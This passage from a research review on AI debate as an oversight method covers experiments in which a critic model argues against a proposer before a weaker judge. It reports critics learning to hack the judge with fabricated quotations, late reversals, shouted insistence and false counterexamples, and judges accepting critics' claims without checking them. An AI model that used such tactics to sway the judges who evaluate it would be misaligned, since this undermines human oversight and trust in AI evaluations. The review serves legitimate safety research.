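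Quibbles aren't gambles either, since a critic that would otherwise get no votes risks nothing by quibbling. A fabricated quotation is closer to a gamble, because a judge who notices it might distrust everything else the critic writes, but the weakened judge was so credulous that this risk was small. The late reversal looks like the riskiest tactic, since it contradicts the critic's own earlier statement, but it also worked on the Llama judge.

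These results show that models in this role will learn whatever tactics persuade the judge, but not that critics take more risks when they are behind. Neither team reported how often each tactic appeared against correct and incorrect solutions. To find out whether critics take more risks when behind, researchers could record the judge's credence after it reads the solution but before it reads the critique, then compare critics that start far behind with critics that start ahead. They would also need to vary who speaks last without changing how much each side says, because the debates with an extra reply by the proposer changed both at once.

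### Whether it matters that the critic lies

Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer. A proposer that must satisfy a judge despite such a critic should learn to give answers that are correct and very clearly explained. The experiment with the misleading critic supports their position, since its lies misled the weakened judge without making the proposer's answers less accurate.

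When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the critic pointed out specific mistakes when there were any. But it also made many silly attempts to influence the judge, such as insisting in capital letters that the judge must reject the solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers concluded that the critic was hacking the judge, and they consider this one of the main drawbacks of their method. They think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

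A word limit on the critic removes some honest criticism along with the padding. In 100 words, a critic can say that a minimum is unattainable, as it rightly did in one published debate, and the judge can then check. But it may not be able to explain a subtle error in a long argument, and a judge who doesn't understand the error will reward the proposer for it. A looser limit lets through more padding. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

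Another problem is that the same model played both roles in both experiments, so every reward for a successful lie changed the weights that also produce the answers users see. Throwing away the critic's text doesn't undo those changes. Kenton and colleagues say that the main reason to use debate is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour in training, because a model that often gets away with cheating may become more willing to cheat in general. That concern seems to apply to the critic's rewarded lies too. The different prompts for the two roles may confine the lying to the critic, but the team measured only whether the proposer's final answers were right, not whether the model had become less honest elsewhere. Separate weights for the critic would reduce this danger but require twice the memory.

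Testing on mathematics also favours the view that only the answer matters, because the judge can check the critic's claims against a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of judgment or taste. On those questions, a lying critic might move the proposer towards answers that are merely hard to attack.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

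If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid teaching a model to bluff. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among many samples from existing models, a method called best-of-N. For each question, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, a total of more than 50,000 model calls. The critic was not allowed to concede. A weaker model judged each debate by answering yes or no to whether the solution was correct, and the proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes".

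The researchers could then imitate training by selecting the samples that did best. An optimized critic writes, say, ten critiques and uses the one that lowers the judge's confidence most. An optimized proposer selects among its solutions in a similar way, taking the expected critique into account. The 28 questions, all chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong, covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

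When only the judge evaluated solutions to the programming questions, optimizing the proposer raised the judge's confidence but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Also optimizing the critic barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal helped with programming and the puzzles but made the chosen proofs less accurate.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques had no consistent effect on the proposer's accuracy, though the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. This is mildly reassuring for a critic that must sometimes attack correct solutions. If persuasive but false critiques had been common, choosing the most damaging one should have defeated many correct solutions and made the proposer less accurate. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped a great deal when the resulting scores were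 averaged. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

One of the published critiques persuaded the judge with a false claim. The solution to a programming question contained a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gave 6. The true value is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. One critic also calculated 6, wrongly concluded that the formula was right in this case, and left the judge 59 percent confident in the solution. Another calculated 4, announced that this "definitively breaks the formula", and brought the judge's confidence down to zero. The second critic reached the right verdict, but through a miscalculation that the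 judge didn't notice. A critic could have used the same kind of false counterexample against a correct formula.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary experiments, critics that stayed frozen while the proposer trained gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, so they regard training the two together as essential. The disagreement may arise because best-of-N picks a sample separately for each question, so it can't select for a trick that works on every question, whereas training can. Kenton and colleagues found that what the model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned from the true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer might therefore learn to defeat a frozen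 critic in general, which selecting the best of ten samples wouldn't reveal.

### When the critic may agree

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree with the proposer. It explained its decision, and a weaker judge then ruled on the answer. The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones. The table shows the change in that score, in percentage points, and how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

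| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

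The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen models shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge kept doing its own checking. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written.

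Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer, and it rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic's mistakes were usually endorsements of wrong answers and seldom invented objections to correct ones. The critics in the Qwen and Gemini experiments ended up with the opposite pattern. So a model that is free to agree doesn't normally fabricate flaws, at least before it is trained to win. Speeches after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

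*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later article that added mathematics, reported gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. Some of these gains reflect how badly consultancy did. On mathematics with the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682. A judge who saw only the answer scored 0.750, so the critic here did no more than offset the harm done by the proposer's advocacy.

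The same article shows how much a judge depends on the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The other two pairings showed the same pattern. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would also do worse alone, so the critic didn't cause the whole difference. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although their prompts told them to check. A critic trained to win could exploit this.

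Julian Michael, who led the earlier debates between people about short stories, objected that this was a more elaborate way of grading answers, not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed and said they planned to train models on both this game and a zero-sum version. In their proposed reward for the version with a free critic, debaters who agree get nothing, unless both are wrong, when both lose. When they disagree, one gains and the other loses. If the gain and the loss are equal, the critic should attack only if it has a better than even chance of winning, just as when agreement counts as a draw. Attacking a correct answer would lose reward on average with a careful judge, but gain it with a judge that follows a mistaken critic more than half the time.
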